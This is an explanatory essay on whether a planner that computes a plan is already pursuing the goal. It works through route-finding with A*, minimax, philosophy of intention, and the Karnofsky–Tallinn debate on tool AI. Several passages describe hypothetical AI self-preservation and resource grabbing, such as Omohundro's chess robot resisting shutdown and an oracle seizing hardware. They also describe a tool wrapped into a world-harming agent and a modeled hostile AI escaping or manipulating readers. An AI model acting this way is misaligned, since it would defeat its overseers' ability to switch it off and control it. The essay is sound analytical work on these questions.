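# Whether computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing that goal

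## How a planner finds a plan, and what "pursuing a goal" can mean

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions predicted to bring about a stated result. Navigation software plans a route to an address. Other planners work out the motions of a robot arm, the configuration of a satellite or the unloading of cars at a port. Some planners show the plan to a person, who may follow it or discard it. Others send it to motors or other software, which carry it out.

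Since 2012, people have disagreed about how much that difference matters. That year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even a very capable AI could work out the best plan for a goal and only display it, and so have no goal of its own. On the opposing view, usually associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, any program powerful enough to find such plans already has preferences about how the world turns out. The claim behind this view, called the identity claim here, is that computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing that goal. If the identity claim is true, disconnecting a planner from its motors removes only one of the ways it could be dangerous. Otherwise, people might be able to consult a planner far more capable than themselves without having built something with aims of its own.

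A small program holds a road map of four towns and computes the shortest route to any destination a user types in. If a cable connects the program to a car, it sends the route to the car's controls and the car drives there. Otherwise, it prints the route on a screen. The unplugged program is a reporting planner, meaning that its only output is a description of plans for a person to read. The program and the car together are an agent, meaning a system that executes the actions it selects. (The *Introduction* to *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) uses "agent" more broadly, for any entity that can interact with its environment, which arguably includes a program that prints to a screen.) Is the unplugged program already pursuing the goal of reaching the destination, or does pursuit begin only when the program is connected to the car?

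The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes Karnofsky's own example of this kind, in which he describes Google Maps as a program that scores several routes and displays the best.

### The parts of a planner

The candidate actions are the moves open to the traveller in each town. From the starting town S, the traveller can drive to A or B. The world model predicts what would follow from an action. Here it is the road map, which lists where each road leads and the cost of driving it. The objective is the rule the planner uses to score the predicted result of each candidate plan. For the route planner, a route must end at the destination, and among routes that do, a lower total cost is better. Search means generating candidate plans and comparing their scores. The output is whatever the program sends out at the end, such as a line of text or a series of commands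 to a car.

*Solving Problems by Searching*, a set of study notes on a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, gives a compact notation for most of this. Actions(s) is the set of moves available in state s, Result(s, a) is the state that follows when the traveller does a in s, and c(s, a, s′) is the cost of that step. So Actions(S) contains two drives, and Result(S, drive to A) is A. A path is a sequence of actions, and a solution is a path from the initial state to a goal state.

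The word "goal" in that last sentence is technical. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a textbook of that name, Nau (2025) says that deliberation implies a representation of the problem, a solver, an end to aim at, and perhaps some use of past experience, but need not imply consciousness. In this vocabulary every planner has a goal, including the unplugged one, because without a destination there would be nothing to compute. But the goal here is an input, like the map. A user can change it completely by typing in a different address, and nobody would say that the program had changed its mind. The two sides disagree about whether such an input can amount to a goal in some weightier sense.

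The world model also comes in two kinds, and the system needs different ones depending on whether the cable is connected. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso distinguish descriptive models, the "know what" of an action, from operational models, the "know how". To plan to take a book from a shelf, a person needs to know where the book is and whether it is within reach. Actually taking it also involves finding a position for each finger, and perhaps asking another reader to step aside. A road map is purely descriptive, since it gives the cost of the road from S to A but not how to change gear. The unplugged planner needs only a descriptive model. The car also needs operational models for steering, braking and reacting to anything that walks into the road. The two versions therefore differ by much more than a cable, although the extra machinery all lies outside the search.

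The objective and the output are the easy parts of the route planner, since the user types an address and gets back a list of roads. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky analyzed an imagined Google Maps for all kinds of problems and identified four components that nobody had yet explained how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a world model, a planning element that does not try every possible action, and a function that explains the result to the user. The first and last are no longer trivial when the request is something like "find a cure for this disease". Of the four, the planning element is the one with a well-understood method, at least on road maps.

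### One search by hand

That method is A* (pronounced "A-star"). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), which illustrates it with this sort of problem, finding a shortest route between cities connected by roads. Yudkowsky said he would try A* first if he had to design Google Maps.

Suppose that the destination is G and that the map has four roads. S–A costs 2, S–B costs 5, A–G costs 6 and B–G costs 2. The program also has a rough estimate of the distance remaining to G from each town: 6 from S, 4 from A, 2 from B and, of course, 0 from G itself. For each town n that it comes across, it computes

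f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route from S to n found so far and h(n) is the estimate of what remains. The sum is a guess at the cost of a whole trip by way of n. At each step the program takes the open town with the lowest f, looks up the roads that lead out of it, and computes f for the towns at the other end. A town is open if the program has come across it but has not yet examined it.

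| Town examined | What the program computes | Open towns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S | A: 2 + 4 = 6; B: 5 + 2 = 7 | A at 6, B at 7 |
| A | G by way of A: 8 + 0 = 8 | B at 7, G at 8 |
| B | G by way of B: 7 + 0 = 7, which replaces 8 | G at 7 |
| G | G is the destination, so the search ends | none |

After examining A, the program has a complete route to G at a cost of 8. It keeps searching because B is still open with an f of 7, so there could be a lower-cost route through B. Under Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's rule, the search ends only when the destination has the lowest f of all the open towns. The program examines B next and finds a lower-cost route to G. For each town, it has stored a pointer to the previous town on the best route so far. It follows these pointers back from G to B and from B to S, then returns the plan S–B–G at a cost of 7.

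Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, call an estimate admissible if it never exceeds the true cost of the lowest-cost path to the goal, and Hart, Nilsson and Raphael prove that A* always finds a lowest-cost route with such estimates. Their example is the airline distance between two cities, since no road between them can be shorter. The estimates on this map are admissible because none exceeds the true remaining cost, which is 7 from S, 6 from A and 2 from B. If the estimate at B is raised from 2 to 4, the guarantee no longer holds. B's total becomes 9, so the program selects G at 8 and returns the worse route through A. If the estimate at B stays at 2 and the estimate at A is corrected from 4 to the true 6, the search gets shorter. A's total becomes 8, and the program goes from S to B to G without examining A. The objective is the same in every run and only the quality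 of the estimates changes, though an onlooker might find the last run more purposeful because every step lies on the way to G.

On large problems, even a planner with good guesses may have too much to examine, so designers often give up the guarantee of a lowest-cost plan to gain speed. Yudkowsky mentions weighted A*, a faster variant that guarantees only a route whose cost is within a known factor of the lowest. The plan such a planner returns depends on the details of its algorithm as well as on its objective.

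The figures in the table are the same whether the cable is plugged in or not. The program computes 6, 7 and 8, discards the route through A and chooses the route through B, and it never checks whether it will then print the route or drive it. An engineer who watched only the arithmetic could not tell whether a car was connected. "Examining A" means reading the roads out of A from a map, without driving there.

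Textbooks treat this separation as routine. *Solving Problems by Searching* divides problem-solving into four phases: formulating a goal, formulating the problem, search and execution. The search takes place in a model before any action in the real world. *Problem Solving as Search* (Poole and Mackworth, 2010) likewise describes an agent that can find its whole sequence of actions before it has to act.

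In practice the phases often mix. A fixed sequence of actions is enough if the world is fully predictable and the map is right. Otherwise it is safer to keep checking. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe a common arrangement, the receding horizon, in which a system plans part of the way, carries out one or a few actions, and then plans again from where it ends up. A car in city traffic would run the search hundreds of times in one trip. Each run would still be the kind of arithmetic shown in the table, but its starting point would depend on what the car had just done.

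### Five senses of pursuing a goal

In ordinary speech, "pursuing a goal" can mean several things, which we can use the route planner to distinguish. At least five of them matter here. An argument that establishes one may show nothing about the other four, so we should judge the arguments for and against the identity claim by which sense they establish.

1. Selection: picking options by an objective. The route planner does this when it keeps S–B–G and drops S–A–G because 7 is less than 8. An optimizer, in the broad sense of the word, is any process that selects from many possibilities those that score high on an objective, and by that definition the program is an optimizer whether or not anyone has plugged in the cable.

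2. Influence: choosing outputs for their effects on the world. Suppose that the driver distrusts the road through B and would stay at home on seeing it recommended. A program that predicted this, and that chose its printout so as to get the driver to G, would print the dearer route through A, whereas the program in the worked example has no model of the driver and prints S–B–G regardless.

3. Execution: carrying out the plan. With the cable in, the car drives from S to B and on to G. With the cable out, nothing moves unless a person decides to drive.

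4. Persistence: keeping at the result, and replanning, when obstacles arise. Say that the car reaches B and finds the road to G closed. One car stops at the barrier because its list of instructions has run out; another registers that its position does not match the prediction, searches again from B, and goes back through S and A at a further cost of 13.

5. Commitment: being bound to the result in the way that a person who intends it is. Someone who has resolved to be in G by evening will normally turn down an invitation that would make the trip impossible (philosophers of action have a detailed account of what such a resolve involves). The persistent car may lack anything of the sort: it reroutes around every closed road, and drops G without resistance the moment somebody types in another address.

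A system can do something later on the list without doing everything before it. A driverless train carries out its journey while selecting very little, because, as Ghallab, Nau and Traverso observe, its designers did the deliberating beforehand and engineered the surroundings to match. Nau gives a mixed case, the warehouse robots of Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics. When an order comes in, software finds the nearest robot and directs it to the right shelving unit, and the robot gets there by following bar-code stickers on the floor. The designers have made the warehouse so predictable that carrying out an action is "just execution" and requires little persistence.

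An agent can also persist toward a goal without much planning. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe a hotel guest, Dana, who sets off for his room after breakfast. He sees that the elevator is on another floor and takes the stairs. Then he remembers that his key is still on the breakfast table and goes back for it. Dana doesn't need to plan such a simple trip, but he monitors what he is doing throughout and adjusts as things happen.

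Engineers therefore give these jobs to different components. In Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's architecture, planning finds what to do, acting turns the chosen steps into commands and reacts to events, and monitoring compares what happened with the prediction and may trigger a recovery. A further function, goal reasoning, reviews whether the system should keep or abandon its commitments. By "commitment" they mean much less than what we attribute to a person who intends something. The division persists in Cambridge University Press's (2025) description of their later textbook, where planning covers which actions to undertake and under what conditions, while acting includes execution, monitoring and reaction to events. This division is a convention for building systems, so a defender of the identity claim can accept it and still hold that a powerful enough search brings influence, or persistence,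 with it.

The convention also leaves somewhat unclear whether printing the route is an action. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso exclude purely internal computation, such as adding 2 and 3, from the actions they study because it does not change the state of the world. But they count communication as an action, like exerting a force or moving, when an agent does it to change its environment or its own state. They concede in a footnote that the line between computing and acting is less sharp for software than for a robot. By their definition, a program that shows a driver the route S–B–G has arguably already acted, though the table above does not predict what the driver will do after reading the route.

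## Earlier answers: knowing a plan, intending it, and the claim that thinking needs goals (1957 to 2008)

A printed route is a list of roads, and people can use a list in more than one way. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) wanted to explain what separates an expression of intention ("I am going to drive to G") from a prediction, without relying on our intuitive sense of the difference. Her best-known comparison, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and lists what is in his basket. The two lists may match word for word, but if both include eggs and the basket has none, the shopper goes back for eggs, whereas the detective crosses out the word. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

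A planner contains something like each list. In the worked example, the program gives the route S–B–G a cost of 7. If the trip turns out to cost 9, someone should correct the map, so the number works like the detective's list. The objective works more like the shopper's list, because when the program finds that the route through A costs more than the route through B, it keeps the objective and replaces the route. But that route is only an entry in the program's own memory. For the objective to direct anything on the road, the system would have to respond to a car in the wrong town by moving the car. Only the connected version does that, and only if it replans. Anscombe's comparison therefore supports the identity claim only in the sense of selection, not in any sense further down the list.

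Anscombe also had a test for intention. A person's statement about what she will do expresses an intention, and not just a prediction, if the question "Why?" applies to it. We can loosely ask the same question about the route planner's choice of B, and the answer is that 7 is less than 8. The program contains no reason to go to G at all, though the user who typed in the address presumably has one.

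### Recipes and commitments

A cook who has memorized a cookbook knows hundreds of plans for dinner but is not thereby making hundreds of dinners. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that someone's "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, such as a function from circumstances to actions, or a state of mind.

Having a plan, as opposed to knowing one, involves commitment, which Bratman (1987) analyzed in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, identifies three features of this commitment: an intention controls what a person does when the time comes, resists reconsideration, and gives her a starting point for further reasoning. In one of Bratman's examples, he intends to go to Tanner later in the day, so he treats the question of whether to go as settled. He may reopen it if he learns something new or comes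 to want something else. People may be ready to reconsider whenever things differ slightly from what they expected, or only after something like an earthquake. Bratman explains such commitments partly by the fact that deliberation takes time, so we can't start it afresh at every moment.

The same problem arises for robots. Bratman, Israel and Pollack wrote in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that until the late 1980s, AI planners typically built plans before, and separately from, executing them, and assumed that the world wouldn't change in the meantime. They proposed an architecture for an agent in a changing world. The agent has a "plan library" of recipes, which they regard as a subset of its beliefs, those about which actions would be useful for which purposes. They reserve the word "plan" for what the agent has adopted.

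In this architecture, the means-end reasoner does the job of a planner. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, the reasoner may propose two options, going to the library and going to the bookstore. A filter then removes options that clash with the agent's other plans. For example, someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book. An override mechanism lets some incompatible options through so the agent can respond to emergencies. A deliberation process weighs the options that remain, and only its result becomes an intention.

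If this is right, an agent needs to keep working out a plan separate from intending to carry it out, and the identity claim confuses the two. The means-end reasoner works out both the trip to the library and the trip to the bookstore, but the agent may end up intending neither. Likewise, the route planner had a complete route through A before it found the better one through B, but it was never committed to going to A.

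A defender of the identity claim could point out that the means-end reasoner starts work only because the agent has already adopted an end. Among people, too, working out how to do something is often a sign of wanting to do it. But the person who wants the result and the person who works out the plan can be different people. Martha Pollack studied conversations in which one person asks for help and another has to infer what she is trying to do. In an example from Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), someone wants to stop Tom from reading her mail file and asks how to set the permissions so that only faculty can read it. One possible answer is that she can't, but that moving the file into a password-protected subdirectory will keep Tom out. Whoever gives this answer has found a plan for keeping Tom out, but may not care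 whether he reads the file. Pollack implemented her model in SPIRIT, a small demonstration system that answered questions about computer mail and was arguably a very modest reporting planner.

To say what the respondent is inferring, Pollack needed a definition of having a plan. On her account, a person has a plan to achieve something by performing a set of acts provided that she:

1. believes that she can execute each act;
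2. believes that executing the acts will achieve the result;
3. believes that each act plays a role in the plan;
4. intends to execute each act;
5. intends to execute the acts as a way of achieving the result; and
6. intends each act to play a role in the plan.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) summarizes Pollack's definition of having a plan as two beliefs and two intentions. The agent believes that the acts would bring about the result and that she can perform them. She intends to perform each of them, and to bring about the result by doing so. Pollack published the definition again in 1990 in "Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes". The beliefs need not be true. Pollack's plan to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling is to phone the hospital and ask for Kathy's room, and it is still her plan if Kathy has already gone home.

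The unplugged route planner has something like half of this. Its map roughly corresponds to the belief that driving from S to B and on to G gets a traveller to G, but nothing in it corresponds to the intentions. In Pollack's model, people intend actions, and an action combines a type of act, an agent and a time. "Drive from S to B" specifies only the type of act, and the person who picks up the printout supplies the agent and the time.

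Agre and Chapman's *What are plans for?* (1988) similarly distinguishes the view that a plan is a program to be executed from the view that it is a piece of communication, used much like instructions in ordinary language. S–B–G is a program when the computer sends it to the car's controls and a piece of communication when a driver reads it off the screen.

Pollack's definition requires intentions, but it can't by itself prove that a very capable planner has none. She chose it because it suited the task of interpreting people's questions, and she noted that researchers who wrote planning programs treated plans as data structures. A machine could meet her conditions without motors, at least if we extend them as Grosz and Kraus do. They allow an agent's plan to include acts it contracts out, as when Kate's plan for servicing her car includes having someone else change the oil. A planner with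 only a screen could therefore have a plan in the full sense if it intended its readers to carry out the steps. That would involve both influence and commitment, and A* has neither.

What would it take for a machine to be committed to something? Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), gave an answer that engineers could put into a specification. They define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), which belongs to the same tradition of designing agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, restates the most stubborn case, that of the "fanatically committed" agent. For a goal p, the rule is:

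keep p until you believe that p is achieved, or believe that p is unachievable.

A relativized commitment has an additional exit, such as the disappearance of the reason for which the agent adopted the goal.

By this standard, the persistent car of the previous section is closer to being committed than it first appeared. It gives up on G only when it arrives, when no road is left, or when the address changes, so we could call it committed to G relative to the user's request. This commitment involves much less than Bratman's kind, since the car has no other plans for its trip to constrain, but it is a disposition that an engineer can test.

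The rule also fits the unplugged program's search. A* stops when it has found a lowest-cost route to G or has no towns left to examine, so for the fraction of a second it runs, it resembles a fanatic about *finding a route*. But finding a route to G is different from being in G, and the search would stop at the same point even if the town itself had been destroyed.

### "Goals in order to decide how to think"

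The difference between a goal about answers and a goal about the world is also the main difficulty in assessing Yudkowsky's early argument on the subject. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, discussed what he called Oracle AI, a superintelligence that answers human questions instead of acting autonomously in the world. People who proposed it often told him that such a machine wouldn't need any goals, because it would just answer questions. He replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". The argument goes roughly like this:

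1. Of all the outputs that a machine could produce in response to a hard question, very few are good answers.
2. A machine that reliably produces good answers must therefore be a powerful optimization process, one that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities.
3. To hit that target, it has to direct its own thinking: plan what to learn, choose efficient strategies and improve its own code.
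4. A process that directs its thinking toward good answers has the goal of answering questions, and has these other tasks as subgoals.
5. So a superintelligence that only answers questions has goals.

Yudkowsky also offered a reason why people overlook this. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel as though you were pursuing anything. But you wanted to answer, your brain was capable of answering, and you looked at a highly optimized watch you had bought to tell the time.

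The premise about good answers is hard to deny. A journey with twenty junctions and three exits at each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of turns, so a program that returns the single best one has ruled out billions of others. But that figure is the same whether or not the cable is connected. It measures how selective the program is among answers, and we would need a separate measure of how reliably anything ends up at G.

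Yudkowsky's own example of the watch causes trouble for step 2. A watch shows the right one of 720 possible times, and nearly all of the optimization that made this possible took place in a workshop. A good answer is evidence that something was optimized somewhere, not necessarily that the thing giving the answer is optimizing now. So the argument needs step 3, which is plausible for a machine that has to deal with questions its builders never thought of. Even A* does something like this in miniature, since its estimates of the distance to G determine which town it examines next. It does, quite literally, need a destination in order to decide how to think. (Later writers turned this point into an argument about choosing which computations to run.)

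Karnofsky later called Yudkowsky's passage vague, and the complaint seems fairest about step 4. *Dreams of Friendliness* lets readers "quibble about terminology" as long as they accept that the optimization is there and is very powerful. There is little to argue about if having a goal just means selecting. But Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful optimization process without our values is very scary even if it only "wants to answer questions", and whether that follows depends on what the machine's objective covers.

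A comment below the essay, apparently by Tim Tyler, describes an objective for which this would follow. An oracle that scores outcomes by the number of verified correct predictions it has made might try by any means to stop an invading robot army from recycling it for parts, because it could then make no more predictions. This oracle has a target in the world, because its score depends on what happens after it has answered. Another oracle might score each candidate answer for accuracy on the data it already has, print the best one and halt. It might hit an equally small target among answers, but a robot army wouldn't change any of its scores.

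Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a machine of this passive kind in the same discussion. It would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and stop, and people could then query the distribution. Legg called it "a really fancy version of GZIP", after the file-compression program. A commenter named Vladimir objected that assembling accurate beliefs is a narrow target like any other, so the machine would have the usual subgoal of acquiring more computing resources. Legg asked why it would, if the algorithm just updates the distribution and halts. Legg seems to be right, because although more computers might well make the distribution more accurate, the algorithm never compares getting more computers with not getting them. Legg accepted that people could make such a machine dangerous, for instance by modifying it to collect its own data.

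Several of Yudkowsky's other worries don't depend on the oracle having goals. He asked whether it would think about the consequences of its answers and warn users who were about to lose something of value, which a machine with no interest in the world would not do. He was also uneasy about people using powers that none of them could have invented. These are reasons to fear a machine that only reports plans, even if computing a plan for a goal is not the same as pursuing it. He added that he wasn't calling an oracle impossible to build.

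A reply to Legg, apparently by Yudkowsky, raises a harder problem. If someone asks the passive machine what a typical "UnFriendly" AI (one that doesn't share human values) would do, the machine may have to run a detailed model of such an AI to answer well. Would the machine then contain a running UnFriendly AI?

### The opponent inside a chess program

Chess programs offer a much simpler case of a machine that models an adversary. The classic method is minimax search, in which the program looks some moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is for White. It then works backwards. The value V of a position s is

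- the estimate for s, if the search stops there;
- the highest V among the positions that can follow s, if it is White's turn; and
- the lowest V among the positions that can follow s, if it is Black's turn.

Suppose that the program is playing White, that it has two moves available, and that Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Estimate after Black's reply 1 | Estimate after Black's reply 2 | Value of White's move |
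|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Rook move | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The knight move could lead to the best position in the table, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −2, so the program plays the rook move. To choose its move, the program works out Black's best play against everything White might do, using the same method it uses for White but with "highest" and "lowest" exchanged. If computing a plan for a goal were already pursuing that goal, the program would be pursuing Black's victory as well as White's, but it looks for Black's strongest replies to avoid them.

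The identity claim is therefore false as a claim about every plan that a program computes. The program's model of Black is harmless because its only output is a number, which the program uses to choose White's move. Yudkowsky feared that a model of something much cleverer, an UnFriendly AI, might escape through a flaw in the software that contains it or through information that could tempt or manipulate the person who reads the results. Minimax doesn't support that fear, but it can't rule it out for a machine that models its adversaries in far more detail.

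A defender of the identity claim has a good reply to the chess example. The search for Black's replies is a subroutine of a larger program that picks moves in order to win. A human player also looks for her opponent's best reply, and nobody concludes that she wants to lose. So the defender can narrow the claim to say that a program pursues the goal it uses to choose its final output, whatever other goals it considers along the way.

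The narrower claim works well for a chess program in a match. The program selects moves by how well they serve White, makes them, and searches again after each of Black's replies, so it has selection, execution and a fair amount of persistence. But many players use chess programs only for analysis. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes Karnofsky's list of programs that people can easily set up as tools, which includes the chess engine Rybka. A player, who may be studying a game that ended decades ago, can ask for White's best move in a position and then for Black's best answer. The engine still selects the move with the best score each time, but it isn't playing for either side, and no larger program is trying to win.

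## Karnofsky's proposal of 2011 and 2012: calculate the best action, then report it

Karnofsky wrote about chess engines and route planners while reviewing a charity. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organization where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In a GiveWell blog post (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he didn't consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to learn more. In the same post, he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and said it was a shame that many people laughed off discussion of them.

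*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) summarizes the Institute's case roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and will reshape the world to make that number as high as possible. Nobody will be able to stop it, so people need to work out beforehand how to give it a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in line with what humans want. One of Karnofsky's objections was that an AGI might not be trying to maximize anything.

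### The program in the emails

He had developed this idea a year earlier, in a phone call and then six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange. On the phone, Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report its results instead of acting on them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe. A machine might, for example, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer.

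Karnofsky's next email compared prediction to arithmetic. Once people knew how to program arithmetic, computers surpassed them at it almost overnight, without rewriting any of their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too. A day later he sent a two-line program that predicts the outcome of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. This program has a world model but no objective and no search. The user thinks of the actions and judges the outcomes, so the program isn't pursuing a goal even in the sense of selection.

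Tallinn doubted that anyone could keep goals out so easily. An oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI system has parts whose explicit goal is to "maximize X". Karnofsky replied on 18 May with a longer program, which he called the Google Maps AGI. In plain words, it goes like this:

1. Read the user's request and construct a utility function from it. This is the program's objective, and Karnofsky thought that a human-quality understanding of what the user wants would be enough.
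2. Take an action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. Pass the action and a fixed set of data to `prediction_function`, which returns the predicted outcome.
4. Score that outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is higher than the best so far, store the action and its score as the new leader. Repeat from line 2 until the list runs out.
6. Report the leading action. The program breaks it into parts and displays what it predicts at different times and under different assumptions.

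Suppose the user asks for the cheapest route to G on the map with four towns, and line 1 turns this into "10 minus the cost". The route through A costs 8 and scores 2, so it becomes the best route so far. The route through B costs 7 and scores 3, so it replaces the route through A, and the program reports S–B–G. A* gives the same answer without trying every route. Karnofsky's loop would be impractical for a journey with billions of possible routes, but he offered it as a sketch so that Tallinn could point to the line where the danger lay.

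### Tallinn's objections

Tallinn thought `prediction_function` must contain a "full blown oracle", because to predict what an action would do in a world full of people and other computers, it would have to be able to answer almost any question about them. By late June he was calling the function "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath.

Tallinn had earlier proposed that anyone who thought their oracle was safe should test that belief by considering what it would do if asked an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem in computer science). He took it as obvious that the oracle would prefer a future in which it had answered the question. The oracle might also know physics better than its builders, so they would need to explain what kept the computation from having harmful side effects. Karnofsky said only that this was a reasonable question for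 someone worried about an unsafe oracle.

He could have added that Tallinn's word "prefers" assumes what is in dispute. Line 4 scores the predicted outcomes of actions on the list. It doesn't score futures by whether the program finishes its calculation. Any such preference would have to be inside `prediction_function`, whose contents the sketch doesn't specify.

Karnofsky's main answer was that to choose among several actions, a computer has to be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing it, as people do all the time. His function was a formula that takes a digital description of an action and some data and produces a prediction, and he couldn't see how calculating a formula would interfere with the world. This is a good reply to anyone who confuses predicting an action with performing it, but Tallinn was worried about what the machine might do *in order to predict*.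 People who have to make a difficult forecast may phone an expert or run an experiment. Karnofsky's function can't do either, but only because he specified that it works from fixed data.

Tallinn also objected that a tool is very easy to turn into an agent. Someone only has to connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for an action and carries out the result. In one of his examples, the query is which data packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

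Karnofsky agreed that the extension would "probably though not definitely" be trivial. A program that could only send packets might not accomplish as much as an able-bodied person with plenty of money, although he thought a sufficiently clever machine would probably find a way to overpower humans. He also thought people would have little reason to make the extension, since hooking Google Maps up to a car is neither easy nor tempting.

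Tallinn's objection is a strong warning about safety, and Karnofsky largely conceded it, but it counts against the identity claim. If someone has to add a master program to turn the tool into an agent, then the tool wasn't an agent before. The goal of removing oxygen also belongs to the master program, since the same tool would answer a question about *increasing* oxygen just as well.

By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky mostly disagreed about what people would build and how they would use it. Tallinn took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident that, barring disasters, the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no side effects and would not be used to make an AGI of another kind. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn himself put the probability of that outcome at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

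### Two steps

Karnofsky posted his criticism of the Institute on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. In it he reduced the program to two steps and compared it with an agent. In his description, P is whatever quantity the user cares about, and D is the data the program already has.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximize P, given D | The same |
| Step 2 | Summarize the calculation for the user, including A, its likely intermediate results and other high-scoring actions | Execute A |

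The forum post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with an example in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show the plans to a person, who could reject the first no matter how high it scored.

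Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software works as a tool or can easily be made to. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television, but it could instead list its top candidates with their scores. A Google Maps user who dislikes the recommended route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting the first. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as to any set of actions, but denied that any such function drives it.

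Karnofsky wrote that neither step of the tool version, nor the two combined, instructs the program to maximize P. He therefore called it a "category error" to say that such a program wants something. A category error is the mistake of ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind can't have, such as weight to a day of the week.

The first half of this seems right. In Step 1, the program finds the action that *would* maximize P. Finding it doesn't change P, and the program has maximized only a number in its memory.

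"Category error" is probably too strong, though. Karnofsky was willing to think of an agent as having goals, and his agent differs from his tool by one instruction. If adding that instruction can make a program want something, then the claim that the tool wants something is meaningful but false, and his argument needs only that it is false.

Taken literally, the agent in the table isn't very goal-directed either. It calculates A, executes it and stops, like the car that halted at the closed road. It has selection and execution but lacks persistence, which a programmer would have to add with a loop. Tallinn's master program had such a loop, which is partly why it sounds much more goal-directed.

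### Goals by definition

Karnofsky complained that the Institute had never argued for its assumption that an AGI must be an agent. The closest thing he found to a discussion of tools was the passage in *Dreams of Friendliness* about needing goals to decide how to think. He objected that the passage ignored ordinary software. Many programs that search and score already run in tool mode, which would be hard to explain if powerful optimization could not. He thought that Legg and another commenter on the essay had pictured something like his tool, but that the discussion had ended without settling the matter.

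He also distinguished his proposal from the "Oracle AI" that the Institute discussed. As he understood it, an oracle was either an agent with dangerous goals that people had trapped in a box, or an agent whose carefully designed utility function made it want to answer questions helpfully. A tool would have no such desire, so its designers would not need to build one in. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

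People had often referred Karnofsky to a paper on the "basic AI drives" by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) wrote that to call a system an artificial intelligence is to say that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky pointed out that this definition already includes the premise he was disputing.

The definition matters because Omohundro uses it to derive how a system will behave. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot is trying to play chess and can foresee that being switched off would stop it from playing, it will rate that outcome very low and act to prevent it. More computers, energy and matter would help it play better, so it will try to acquire them. It will also protect its utility function, since a future version with different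 goals might stop playing.

This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for the robot Omohundro described, whose objective covers all the chess it will play in the future. It doesn't apply to Rybka when someone uses it for analysis, because Rybka scores board positions, and none of them includes the off switch. Omohundro said that his argument held for sufficiently powerful systems of any design, from neural networks to theorem provers. But it assumes a system that is already trying to accomplish something by acting, so it can't show that a planner pursues a goal.

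### Three conditions

Karnofsky's argument depends on three conditions. He states that the two steps must be separable, builds fixed data into his definition of a tool, and mostly takes for granted that the program doesn't choose its summary to raise P.

The proposal works only if programmers can tell where the calculation ends and the execution begins, so that they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to communicate. Karnofsky suspected that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before executing any, though he wasn't highly confident. He acknowledged that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding it, might rule out a tool mode. But he thought that on most of these routes, nobody would be able to install a Friendly utility function either.

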